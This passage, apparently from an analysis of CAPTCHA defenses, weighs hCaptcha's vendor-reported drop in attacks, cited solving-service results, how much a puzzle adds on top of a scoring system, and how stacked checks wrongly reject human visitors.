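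hCaptcha reports that attack volume regularly fell by 70% to 90% on sites that installed its enterprise product. This is a vendor's before-and-after comparison, and the product also includes invisible detection, so the puzzles may account for only part of the drop. Some attackers may also have moved to easier targets. That would still help the site that installed the product, but it would not reduce abuse on the web as a whole.

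Ousat and colleagues' results give the argument some independent support. Only two of the seven solving services handled hCaptcha, and one of them failed 42% of the time on the hard setting. The other solved every hard puzzle, but hard puzzles still left attackers with fewer services to choose from and longer waits.

A puzzle's added benefit depends on what the other layers miss. Suppose a scoring system catches 72% of an agent's runs and a puzzle catches 6%. If their misses are independent, together they catch about 74%, so the puzzle adds less than two percentage points. A puzzle that stopped half the runs would raise the total to 86%. A puzzle would also add more if it stopped visitors that the scoring system misses, such as the disguised scripted bot in the October comparison, which may be unable to read pictures.

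Each extra layer also wrongly rejects some people. If a scoring system and a puzzle each rejected 5% of human visitors, independently of each other, nearly 10% would fail at least one. A site can reduce this by showing the puzzle only to visitors with a doubtful score and by offering another way in, such as an emailed code, to those who fail. People with unusual browsers or assistive software would probably still see more puzzles than others, because they are more likely to receive a doubtful score.
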